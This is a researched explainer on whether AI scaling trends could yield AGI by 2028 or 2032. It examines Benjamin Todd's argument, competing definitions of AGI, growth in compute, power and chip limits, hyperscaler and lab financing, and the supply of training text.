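# Could current AI scaling trends produce AGI by 2028 or 2032?

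## What does the argument say, and what would count as AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats humans at most cognitive tasks. Forecasts of its arrival range from next year to the next century, partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they define AGI differently. One influential argument is that AGI needs no new scientific breakthrough. Computing power, training data and algorithms have all improved quickly since the early 2010s, and a few more years at the same pace might be enough.

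Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gave the best-known version of this argument in March 2025. The current text, 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, dates from October 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made an earlier version in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He counted the powers of ten that separated GPT-2 from GPT-4, OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2023, and projected the same count forward to 2027. Todd kept the method, added the reasoning models released since, and discussed the objections at greater length.

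### The four drivers

Todd traces recent progress to four things that developers do to a model, starting with pretraining. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During pretraining, it predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and a program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make a better prediction more likely next time. Trillions of repetitions produce a base model, which can continue almost any passage but often does so erratically. Training compute, the total number of calculations used in training, is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) and limits how many parameters and how much text the developer can use.

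More training compute lowers the prediction error in a regular way, and researchers call the regularity a scaling law. A common form is

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where L is the error, C the training compute, E a floor that no amount of training removes, and A and α constants that researchers fit to the data. The exponent α is small. If it were 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would remove about 11% of the error above the floor. Steady improvement therefore takes exponentially growing compute, which is why the argument depends so heavily on growth rates.

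In the older form of reinforcement learning, human raters judge a model's outputs, and further training favours the kind they prefer. This made base models into usable chatbots. The form that became popular in 2024 uses problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and code. The model writes out a chain of reasoning, a program checks the final answer, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. The method fails if the model almost never reaches a correct answer, because there is then nothing to strengthen, so it needed good base models first. OpenAI applied it to GPT-4o to produce o1, which scored 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. People with PhDs in the relevant fields score about the same, while GPT-4 did only slightly better than random guessing.

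The third driver is test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while working on an answer. Todd estimates that GPT-4o could make use of about a minute of thought and o1 about an hour, measured by how much text a person could produce in that time. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on coding problems rose by equal amounts each time its thinking time was multiplied by the same factor, up to a hundredfold increase. Here too, steady gains require exponentially more compute. On one famous open problem in mathematics, OpenAI's models have since produced over 100 billion tokens (word fragments), which 80,000 Hours equates with more than a thousand years of human thinking.

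The last factor is agents, which are models with tools and memory that can carry out many steps towards a goal. Software around the model, known as scaffolding, prompts it for a plan, carries out the action it selects, stores the result and prompts it for a revised plan, repeating until the job is done or has clearly failed. Errors compound over these steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a 20-step task about 12% of the time (0.9^20), but raising its accuracy per step to 99% raises its success rate to about 82%. Because a fairly small gain in reliability can turn a useless agent into a useful one, Todd expects progress in agents to look sudden.

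Since 2025, pretraining has grown more slowly, and reinforcement learning, a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024, now takes up most of it. The October 2026 text also lists a fifth driver, which nobody has found yet. Todd notes that researchers have found a new driver every year or two, and he expects at least one more by 2030, perhaps a way for models to learn from less data or to keep learning after release.

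With that addition, Todd is partly extrapolating the past rate of invention, whereas "no breakthrough needed" suggests that existing methods will suffice if companies scale them up. He argues that researchers look for a new method when the current one runs into diminishing returns, and that they will keep finding new ones while compute and talent grow. This is plausible and fits what happened in 2024, but the rate of invention is harder to measure than FLOP.

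### The argument in five premises

Todd does not number his steps. Laid out in order, they are:

1. The four drivers rest on two inputs, computing power and better algorithms. Money buys the first and researchers produce the second.
2. Both inputs can keep growing at roughly recent rates until 2028, and perhaps until 2032.
3. Capability has followed the inputs.
4. If the trends continue, they lead to AI that can do AI research, and such AI could speed up its own development.
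5. Some time between 2028 and 2032, money, chips, power and researchers run short and the inputs slow down. If AGI has not arrived by then, the chance of it arriving in any given year falls.

The two dates come from premise 2, which concerns supply, rather than from an estimate of when machines will reach human level. For 2028, Todd could point to data centres that companies were already building and to a price of about $10 billion for a training run, which the largest companies could pay out of profits. The 2032 date is less firm. It is the end of the range, also used in premise 5, in which he expects shortages to become serious, and it relies on his judgement that the research workforce can easily keep growing until the end of the decade but that its growth will probably slow in the early 2030s.

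Premise 4 does include such an estimate, and it also points to 2028. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. The tasks come mostly from software and AI engineering. In early 2025, METR's trend line reached tasks of several weeks by the end of 2028. So the time-horizon trend and the supply side both support 2028, but only the supply side supports 2032. Todd has since shifted slightly, from expecting the drivers to continue "until 2028 and perhaps until 2032" in his 2025 summary to "until at least 2028" in the new one, although he still puts the moment of truth between 2028 and 2032.

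He supports premise 3 with tests on which scores rose steadily as training compute grew. Scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of questions chosen because language models did poorly on them, climbed across a thousandfold range of compute. OpenAI's coding models solved progressively harder problems across a 100,000-fold range. The problems were new to the models, but they were short and had definite answers, unlike most paid work.

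Premise 4 ends at AI that can do AI research, which Todd said in 2025 he was most interested in forecasting. To get from there to AGI, automated research would have to speed up progress enough to fix the remaining weaknesses. Someone could accept the first four premises, doubt that this would happen, and reasonably expect no AGI by 2032.

### The effective-compute sum

The arithmetic behind premises 2 and 3 combines two growth rates. Training compute for leading models has grown about 4x a year. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that reach the same performance with less compute, has cut the compute needed for a given result about tenfold every two years, or roughly 3x a year. Effective compute is the product of the two:

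4 × 3 = 12x a year

OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 after training it with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Five more years at those rates give:

- training compute: 4^5 = 1,024, or about 2 × 10^28 FLOP
- algorithms: 3^5 = 243
- effective compute: 1,024 × 243 ≈ 250,000

Todd's own figure is 300,000, and rounding explains most of the difference. Tenfold growth every two years is about 3.16x a year, or 316x over five years, and 1,024 × 316 is about 324,000.

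He puts the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at about 300,000 as well. GPT-2 could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs. GPT-4 beat most high-school students at college entrance exams. If the trends hold, developers will be able to take another step of that size by 2028.

The result is sensitive to its inputs, though, because growth compounds. Elsewhere, 80,000 Hours expects companies to "at least triple" the compute available for training each year. Five years at 3x would give 243 × 243, or about 59,000, which is less than a quarter of the first answer. The comparison with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is also looser than it was in early 2025. Almost all the compute in that step went into pretraining. The calculation now has to count a FLOP of reinforcement learning as equal to a FLOP of pretraining, and there is no strong reason to think the two add the same amount of general ability.

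### What would count as AGI

Forecasts in a 2023 survey of AI researchers varied greatly with the wording of the question. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports that the median respondent expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. The median forecast for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, although the two descriptions sound similar.

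The definitions in current use differ at least as much. Roughly from the least demanding to the most:

| Definition | What the AI must do | Met by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Handle a wide range of topics, tasks and languages | Two well-known researchers thought so in 2023 |
| One-hour reasoning | Reason better than almost anyone, given an hour | Todd thought so, more or less, in 2025 |
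| Competent AGI | Match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | Disputed |
| Almost all remote work | Do nearly any computer-based job for less than a human costs | No |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Make a company's human AI researchers unnecessary | No |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Beat top human experts at virtually all tasks | No |

Todd's own definition has moved up this list. In 2025 he meant AI at human level or better "at most cognitive tasks". In the October 2026 text he means a system that does "almost all cognitive tasks better than humans", which covers more tasks and requires better performance. Todd thinks the label matters little, since systems that fall short of it could still have transformative effects. That is reasonable for someone deciding how to prepare, but estimating a probability requires a fixed definition, and a forecast made under the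 first wording does not apply to the second.

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, is the source of the term "Competent AGI". It replaces a single threshold for AGI with a scale that grades systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. "Competent" starts at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Systems are compared only with people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent writers. The tasks include learning new skills but exclude physical work.

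Morris and colleagues consider Competent AGI the best match for most earlier definitions. They put the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", two levels higher, at Exceptional. A system could therefore be AGI by the usual academic standard and fall well short of OpenAI's. The generality row in the table comes from Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that language models such as GPT-4 already were AGIs because they could attempt almost any kind of task. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth is not enough if the answers are unreliable, and rated those models Emerging.

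Nobody has yet run the test that would settle whether a current system is Competent. In March 2026, another DeepMind group wrote in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) that the field had no clear framework for measuring progress, and proposed one. The framework splits cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and compares a system on unseen tasks with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. This sample is easier to outperform than skilled adults, but the framework covers all ten faculties, and a system below the human median on even one is likely to struggle with some real-world work. The DeepMind group found large gaps in the tests available for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking).

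The "almost all remote work" standard also depends on cost and on how well AI handles the many unusual cases. Todd expected in 2025 that AI might meet this standard well after it could contribute to AI research. SAR and TED-AI, the research-automation milestones, come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define SAR as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than keep a team of the world's best researchers without AI. SAR is narrow, so an AI might reach it and still misread photographs or negotiate badly. TED-AI rules out such weaknesses, and the group also describes it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. The group's members now think SAR will probably arrive during 2027, but give TED-AI only a 35–65% chance of arriving in the same period.

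These differences became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. ARC Prize runs a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments that a system must work out for itself. It measured 62.7% for Astra using its standard software, and the score rose to 99.9% with an adapter that let the model keep its hidden reasoning between requests. ARC Prize called this important progress but declined to call it AGI.

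Astra's other results vary so much by task that a mathematician and an office manager could both describe their experience of it accurately and still disagree about whether it is AGI. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would it take for AGI to have really arrived?"; 吴, 2026) lists scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on a test that resembles ordinary office processes.

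Aguilera Briones tried to make the point systematically by judging, under five families of definition, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He found the claim supported only under definitions based on task performance. It was not supported under DeepMind's levels, or under definitions based on human psychometrics or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. He could not reach a verdict under the economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. He chose and scored the definitions by himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and Astra's puzzle scores have since weakened his case on skill learning. He still seems right that the verdicts differ because the definitions measure different things, which means better models will satisfy them at different times.

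### From inputs to abilities

Even if the inputs grow 250,000-fold by 2028, that alone does not determine what the resulting systems can do. A scaling law predicts a model's error at guessing text, and with the illustrative exponent of 0.05 used above, this increase would remove about 46% of the error above the floor. Nobody can work out from that percentage whether a model could manage a building site or direct a research programme. Todd concedes this in his summary, where he expects major gains but adds that "we don't know how large they'll be". His case therefore also needs evidence that links a measurable quantity to the abilities that would count as AGI.

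Forecasters have tried several ways to link computing trends to AGI. The oldest is to estimate how much computing the human brain does, then find the year when machines will have as much. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated the compute needed to train a brain-sized system, allowed for better algorithms, and reached a median of 2050. The approach is far too coarse to distinguish 2028 from 2032, but AI Futures Project still thinks it has a surprisingly good record, because its early users took fast progress seriously when few others did.

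Revenue is another possible threshold for AGI. Todd reasons that AI earning $10 trillion a year could probably do most remote work, though he calls the figure an order-of-magnitude guess. The AI Futures Project ran a similar extrapolation to $100 trillion and said it was unclear what level of revenue would count as AGI. At the growth rate it used, 4.1x a year, raising the threshold tenfold delays the date by about 20 months.

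Benchmarks measure ability more directly, and the one forecasters have recently relied on most is METR's time horizon. It has the same problem. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had been using it to forecast the Automated Coder, an AI for which a company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they say they do not know what time horizon such an AI would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies until the speed-up is large enough to match an Automated Coder, but they also have to estimate how large that is.

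## How fast is computing power growing, and can chips, power and money keep up?

The projected 250,000-fold gain in effective compute by 2028 assumes that training compute keeps growing about fourfold a year. Sustaining that growth depends on chip factories, power stations and loans, and researchers have better data on these than on most other parts of the argument. Nearly all the data come from one research institute, Epoch AI, which estimates the world's AI hardware from company accounts, chip sales, building permits and satellite images. Its figures share methods and sources, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

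People often talk about "compute growth" as one number, but several quantities go by that name and they grow at different rates:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier models | 4.8x | Since 2020 |
| World stock of AI chips | 3.3x | Since 2022 |
| New chip capacity added each quarter | 2.5x | Since 2024 (about 6x in 2023) |
| Largest single data centre, by computing capacity | 3.3x | Since August 2024 |
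| Largest single data centre, by electrical power | 2.3x | Since mid-2024 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4x | Since 2023 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3x | Up to late 2026 |

Frontier models are the largest or most capable of their time. Epoch AI measures chip capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (the standard AI chip of 2023) that could do the same number of calculations per second.

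### Is the trend continuing or slowing?

Todd's argument depends on the training compute figure from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, which is also the hardest figure to keep up to date. Data on the leading companies' models are scarce after early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so outsiders cannot directly check whether the trend has held. By Epoch AI's count, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in February 2025. No reliable public figure exists for the largest training run of 2026.

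The hardware at least sets a rough ceiling. The largest data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents since July 2026. An H100 does about 10^15 calculations a second at the 16-bit precision long usual in training, and a large run might achieve 30% of that. A run that used the whole site for 100 days (8.6 × 10^6 seconds) would come to:

1.1 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 8.6 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^27 FLOP

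That is about 140 times GPT-4's training compute, about three and a half years after GPT-4's release, which works out to growth of about 4x a year. One site could therefore have kept the trend going. This doesn't show that any company has used a site this way, and SpaceX rents part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic.

Spending and capacity at the leading companies also fit the trend. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's computing capacity grew roughly 4x a year, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

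Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions of computing capacity worldwide grew about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT had just set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100 chips, but have grown only about 2.5x a year since. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

The slower growth in additions affects the total stock with a delay. If additions keep growing 2.5x a year, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too, because recent additions will make up most of it. The 3.3x in the table is an average that includes the rush of 2023. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, and a November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts growth in compute capacity over the latest year at 2.6x. For a forecast to 2028, 2.6x is a better starting point than 3.3x.

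The record for computing power at a single site has grown in jumps. Colossus 1 set it at 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Colossus 2 raised it elevenfold in 22 months. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when a group of much bigger ones should open. The largest of these, Meta's Hyperion, should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. Epoch AI calls this a return to trend, though its trend line would reach about 5 million by then. The trend's growth rate is uncertain because it comes from only ten data points. When the researchers varied their data within plausible errors, the rate ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year.

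### Why the largest training runs have outgrown the chip supply

If the stock of chips grows about threefold a year, training compute can grow nearly fivefold only until developers exhaust other ways to increase it. One way has been to train for longer. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have lengthened by 1.4x a year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, partly because better methods appear while a run is under way. On the current trend, the largest runs will reach that length around 2027 (90% confidence interval: 2025 to 2029). Without this lengthening, growth in training compute would fall from 4.8x a year to about 3.4x, which is close to the growth rate of the largest data centre.

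The leading companies have also been taking a larger share of the world's chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used an estimated 10–15% of the capacity in operation, and the five developers with the most compute used less than half in total. The rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers and systems such as those that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

Epoch AI illustrates how long the leading developers can grow faster than the world's total computing capacity. In its example, OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of that capacity in May 2026 and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five, in 2031. If I use the total's more recent growth rate of 2.6x a year instead, they reach 80% in a little over three years, in 2029. Other developers will want chips too, so the two companies' growth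 would have to slow before then.

A company can also move chips from serving customers to training, but growing customer demand makes this harder. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that customers' use of models, counted in tokens, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve them. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand, and the price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. A company short of chips has to choose between training its next model and selling the current one, which brings in the money for training.

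### The limits set by power, chips and latency

The most detailed attempt to find the physical limits is a 2024 feasibility study by Epoch AI. Epoch examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year through 2030 if companies were willing to pay for it. It estimated the largest training run that each scarce resource, including data, would allow, and concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, would likely be possible by 2030.

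They started with the electricity it would need:

1. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed about 1,700 watts including cooling and other equipment, so the total was 27 megawatts.
2. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger.
3. By 2030, chips should do about 4 times as much work per watt. Training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers should save another factor of 2, and runs 3 times as long would spread the work out. Together these give 4 × 2 × 3 = 24.
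4. Power therefore has to rise by 5,000 ÷ 24, or about 200 times, to roughly 6 gigawatts (GW).

Epoch AI estimated that a single campus could get 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030, compared with about 1 GW for an aluminium smelter, one of the most power-intensive kinds of plant. That would allow training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. For a larger run, a company would have to use several sites. Epoch AI notes that Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one cluster. Linking distant campuses at the largest scale would still be new.

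The researchers considered a training run spread across the United States. They expected the country's total data-centre capacity to grow from 40 GW to about 90 GW by 2030, with 60 GW used for ordinary computing and 30 GW left for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one run, it would have about 8 GW, slightly more than the 6 GW required. The estimate of available power ranges from 2 to 45 GW.

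Chip supply was the next constraint. In 2024 it was limited by advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and by the production of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Epoch AI used manufacturers' plans to estimate that one developer could have about 100 million H100-equivalents (range 20 million to 400 million) for training in 2030, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP.

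The last physical limit would remain even with unlimited chips and power. A model learns in a sequence of updates. For each one, a batch of text passes forward through the model's layers and the corrections pass back, and every layer has to wait for the one before it. This puts a floor under the time for an update, so

training time ≥ (total tokens ÷ tokens per batch) × minimum time per update

If each update took at least two seconds, a nine-month training run could fit at most about 12 million updates. Developers can reduce the number of updates by using larger batches, but beyond a "critical batch size" the extra text in each batch adds little. Larger models also have to perform more steps in sequence. Eventually, a run becomes too large to finish in a reasonable time. Researchers call this limit the latency wall, and Epoch AI placed it between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP.

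| Limit | Available in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Latency | Nine-month run at most | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Power is the tightest limit, followed by chips. The headline figure of 2 × 10^29 FLOP lies within both ranges, but so do much smaller figures. At the bottom of the range for training across several sites, power would stop growth at 2 × 10^28 FLOP, the level that fourfold annual growth would reach in 2028. The study therefore provides quite firm support for continued growth to 2028 and suggests that growth to 2030 is the more likely outcome. It provides little evidence about 2032, because two more years of fourfold growth would take the largest run to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, above the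 top of the range for power.

Erdil (2024) calculates that the time chips spend exchanging data will start to hold back training at about the same size, 2 × 10^28, and puts the latency wall at 2 × 10^31. Much larger batches might move both limits. This is more a problem of efficiency than a hard stop, but it could make training runs from 2028 onward more expensive than a simple extrapolation implies.

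### What has changed since the study

A year later, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, reached a similar view. If trends continued, the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, on clusters costing about $200 billion. Epoch expected installed chip capacity to grow only 2.3x a year, but this did not worry its researchers because a single frontier run then used about 2.5% of that capacity. Epoch also said its projections did not show when AGI would arrive. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for US electricity companies, estimates that one training run could draw 4–16 GW in 2030. The 2024 estimate of 6 GW is near the bottom of that range.

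Power has so far been less of an obstacle than the 2024 study suggested. OpenAI had 1.9 GW in total at the end of 2025, and outside forecasters expect it and Anthropic to have 5–6 GW each by the end of 2026. Each company would then draw about as much power in total as the 2030 training run. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that AI computing was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide by July 2026, whereas the study had allowed 30 GW for all American AI data centres in 2030. Record power at a single site doubles every ten months, while record computing capacity doubles every seven because chips are doing more work per watt.

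Chip supply is harder to judge. By the study's ratios, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs 20 to 40 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million in total by the end of 2025, so no company could have come close to such a run. But if the stock keeps growing 2.5x a year, it will reach nearly 800 million by the end of 2029, and the run would need only 3–5% of it.

Manufacturers have to keep up that pace. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the weak points Epoch AI identified in 2024, limited output again in 2025, while the supply of processors themselves did not. Memory now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024.

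### Longer building times

There is a reason to expect slower growth even if nothing physical runs out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, an essay from September 2025, starts from how investors behave. Nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so investors prefer to pay for a smaller increase, wait until the resulting model is on sale, look at the revenue and then decide on the next step. Each step takes longer than the last because larger projects take longer to build:

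| Spending on compute | What the company has to do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | 6 months |
| About $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $300 billion | Have a new chip factory built | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the wait, and the delays accumulate. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and Epoch AI assumed growth of 2.2x a year. A straight extrapolation gives a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but the longer waits delay it to about 2035.

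According to the essay, companies can get around some of this by applying for permits before they have the money and by giving training a larger share of the compute they already own, which might keep training compute growing 5x a year for another year or two. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years.

Events since then have gone against the argument, at least in the short run. By November 2025, Epoch AI (2025) was reporting that developers could build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. The September essay projected that Meta would finish Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but the institute's newer data project 3.7 million H100-equivalents running there at the start of 2028. OpenAI's Greg Brockman has testified that the company will spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Investors have funded new rounds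 before seeing the returns on earlier ones.

The year or more without a site much larger than Colossus 2 does look like what longer building times would produce. The final row of the table has hardly been tested, because chip factories ordered in 2026 would not produce much before 2030 or 2031. I therefore give the lead-time argument little weight for 2028 and much more for 2032.

### Can the companies pay for it?

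A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and another $0.9 billion a year to run. At that price, the 6 GW needed for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would cost about $230 billion, close to the $200 billion given in *AI in 2030*. No AI developer has that much cash. Most rent data-centre capacity, and the initial money for construction comes from the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle.

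Until recently, these companies could pay for their expansion out of their own income. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to early 2026, their capital spending grew about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow, the money the business brings in before any investment, grew about 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. This seems to have happened slightly sooner, since Advisor Perspectives (2026) found that combined spending had begun to exceed operating cash flow by the second quarter.

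On trend, Oracle's capital spending had already exceeded its operating cash flow, Amazon's was about to, and Microsoft's would not until the third quarter of 2028. Amazon's free cash flow, which is what remains after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026). Between January and July, analysts raised their forecast of the group's 2026 spending from $485 billion to about $730 billion.

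All five hyperscalers are still profitable, partly because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its life, but further growth needs outside money. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon has sold bonds. If spending and cash flow both come to about $700 billion in 2026 and keep growing at their recent rates, then in 2028 the companies would spend about $2 trillion and generate about $1.1 trillion in cash. They would have to raise more than $900 billion that year. Markets might provide it, but only if AI was clearly earning a return.

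*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. An annual rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so the two companies have not yet earned that much in twelve months. Their combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, and growth sped up again in 2026 despite the much larger base.

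Compute bills have grown almost as fast. Epoch AI cites an optimistic projection by Anthropic that it would lose $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion in 2025. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, and it was spending about $40 billion on compute. OpenAI was bringing in just over $40 billion and planning to spend $50 billion on compute. Together they had about $105 billion in revenue and $90 billion in compute costs, not counting staff and other expenses.

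At recent growth rates (4x for Anthropic, 3x for OpenAI), next year's compute would cost the two companies about $310 billion. If their revenue triples again, to $315 billion, it will just about cover that, but no company of comparable size has sustained that rate of growth. If revenue only doubles, which would still be extraordinary for companies of this size, they will have to find $100 billion elsewhere.

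You and Bye leave open whether it will. The jump in 2026 came largely from coding agents that became good enough to pay for, and the effect may fade once most of the likely buyers have signed up. If models keep reaching new levels of usefulness, each level could bring in new customers. Financing the next models therefore depends partly on how capable the current ones turn out to be, so a year of weak progress would also make later progress harder to fund.

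Borrowing can cover a gap between revenue and spending for a while. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how lenders put up nearly $50 billion for a build-out that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. About $34.5 billion of that was for chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the guaranteed debt carries 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion has no guarantee, is repaid last and carries 8.5%. Another $15.2 billion of loans is for the data centres, and Google gives similar support there.

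Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for 2027 and probably for 2028, especially as Broadcom and its partners hope to finance more than 20 GW in the same way through 2028. The guarantees are less reassuring over a longer period, because a collapse in demand for AI would reduce Broadcom's income along with Anthropic's, weakening Broadcom just when lenders needed its support.

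Once the leading developers have taken up most of the world's spare chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total, and money becomes a harder problem. Epoch AI estimates that sustaining 4x annual growth would then require capital spending to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would be possible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth considerably. Without that boost, compute would grow more slowly, but even at constant spending, companies would keep adding chips for years, and each generation would be better than the last.

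## Will training data run out, and can reinforcement learning make up for it?

Extra chips improve pretraining only if developers also have more text to train on. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, so

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In 2022, DeepMind researchers measured which split gives the lowest error. They found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, at about 20 tokens per parameter. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts, they demonstrated this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and took the same compute to train, but saw only a quarter as much text.

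Substituting D = 20N into the formula gives

D = √(20C ÷ 6)

The text a developer needs therefore grows with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fourfold each year, the text must double each year. A run the size of GPT-4's needs about 8 trillion tokens, and the 2 × 10^28 FLOP run that the trend reaches in 2028 needs about 260 trillion.

### How much text is there?

The standard estimate of how much text is on the indexed web comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024), written mostly by researchers at Epoch AI. The estimate starts with Google's index of roughly 250 billion web pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text a page and 4 bytes a token, that comes to about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

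Much of this text is of little use. Villalobos and colleagues judged that, after removing duplicates, developers could train on 10–40% of it without losing much performance. But developers can train on good text several times. Adjusting for both, they estimated the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens. If past trends continue, the largest training sets will match that stock in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Many developers "overtrain" smaller models, giving them more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Overtraining by a factor of five would bring the date forward by a year.

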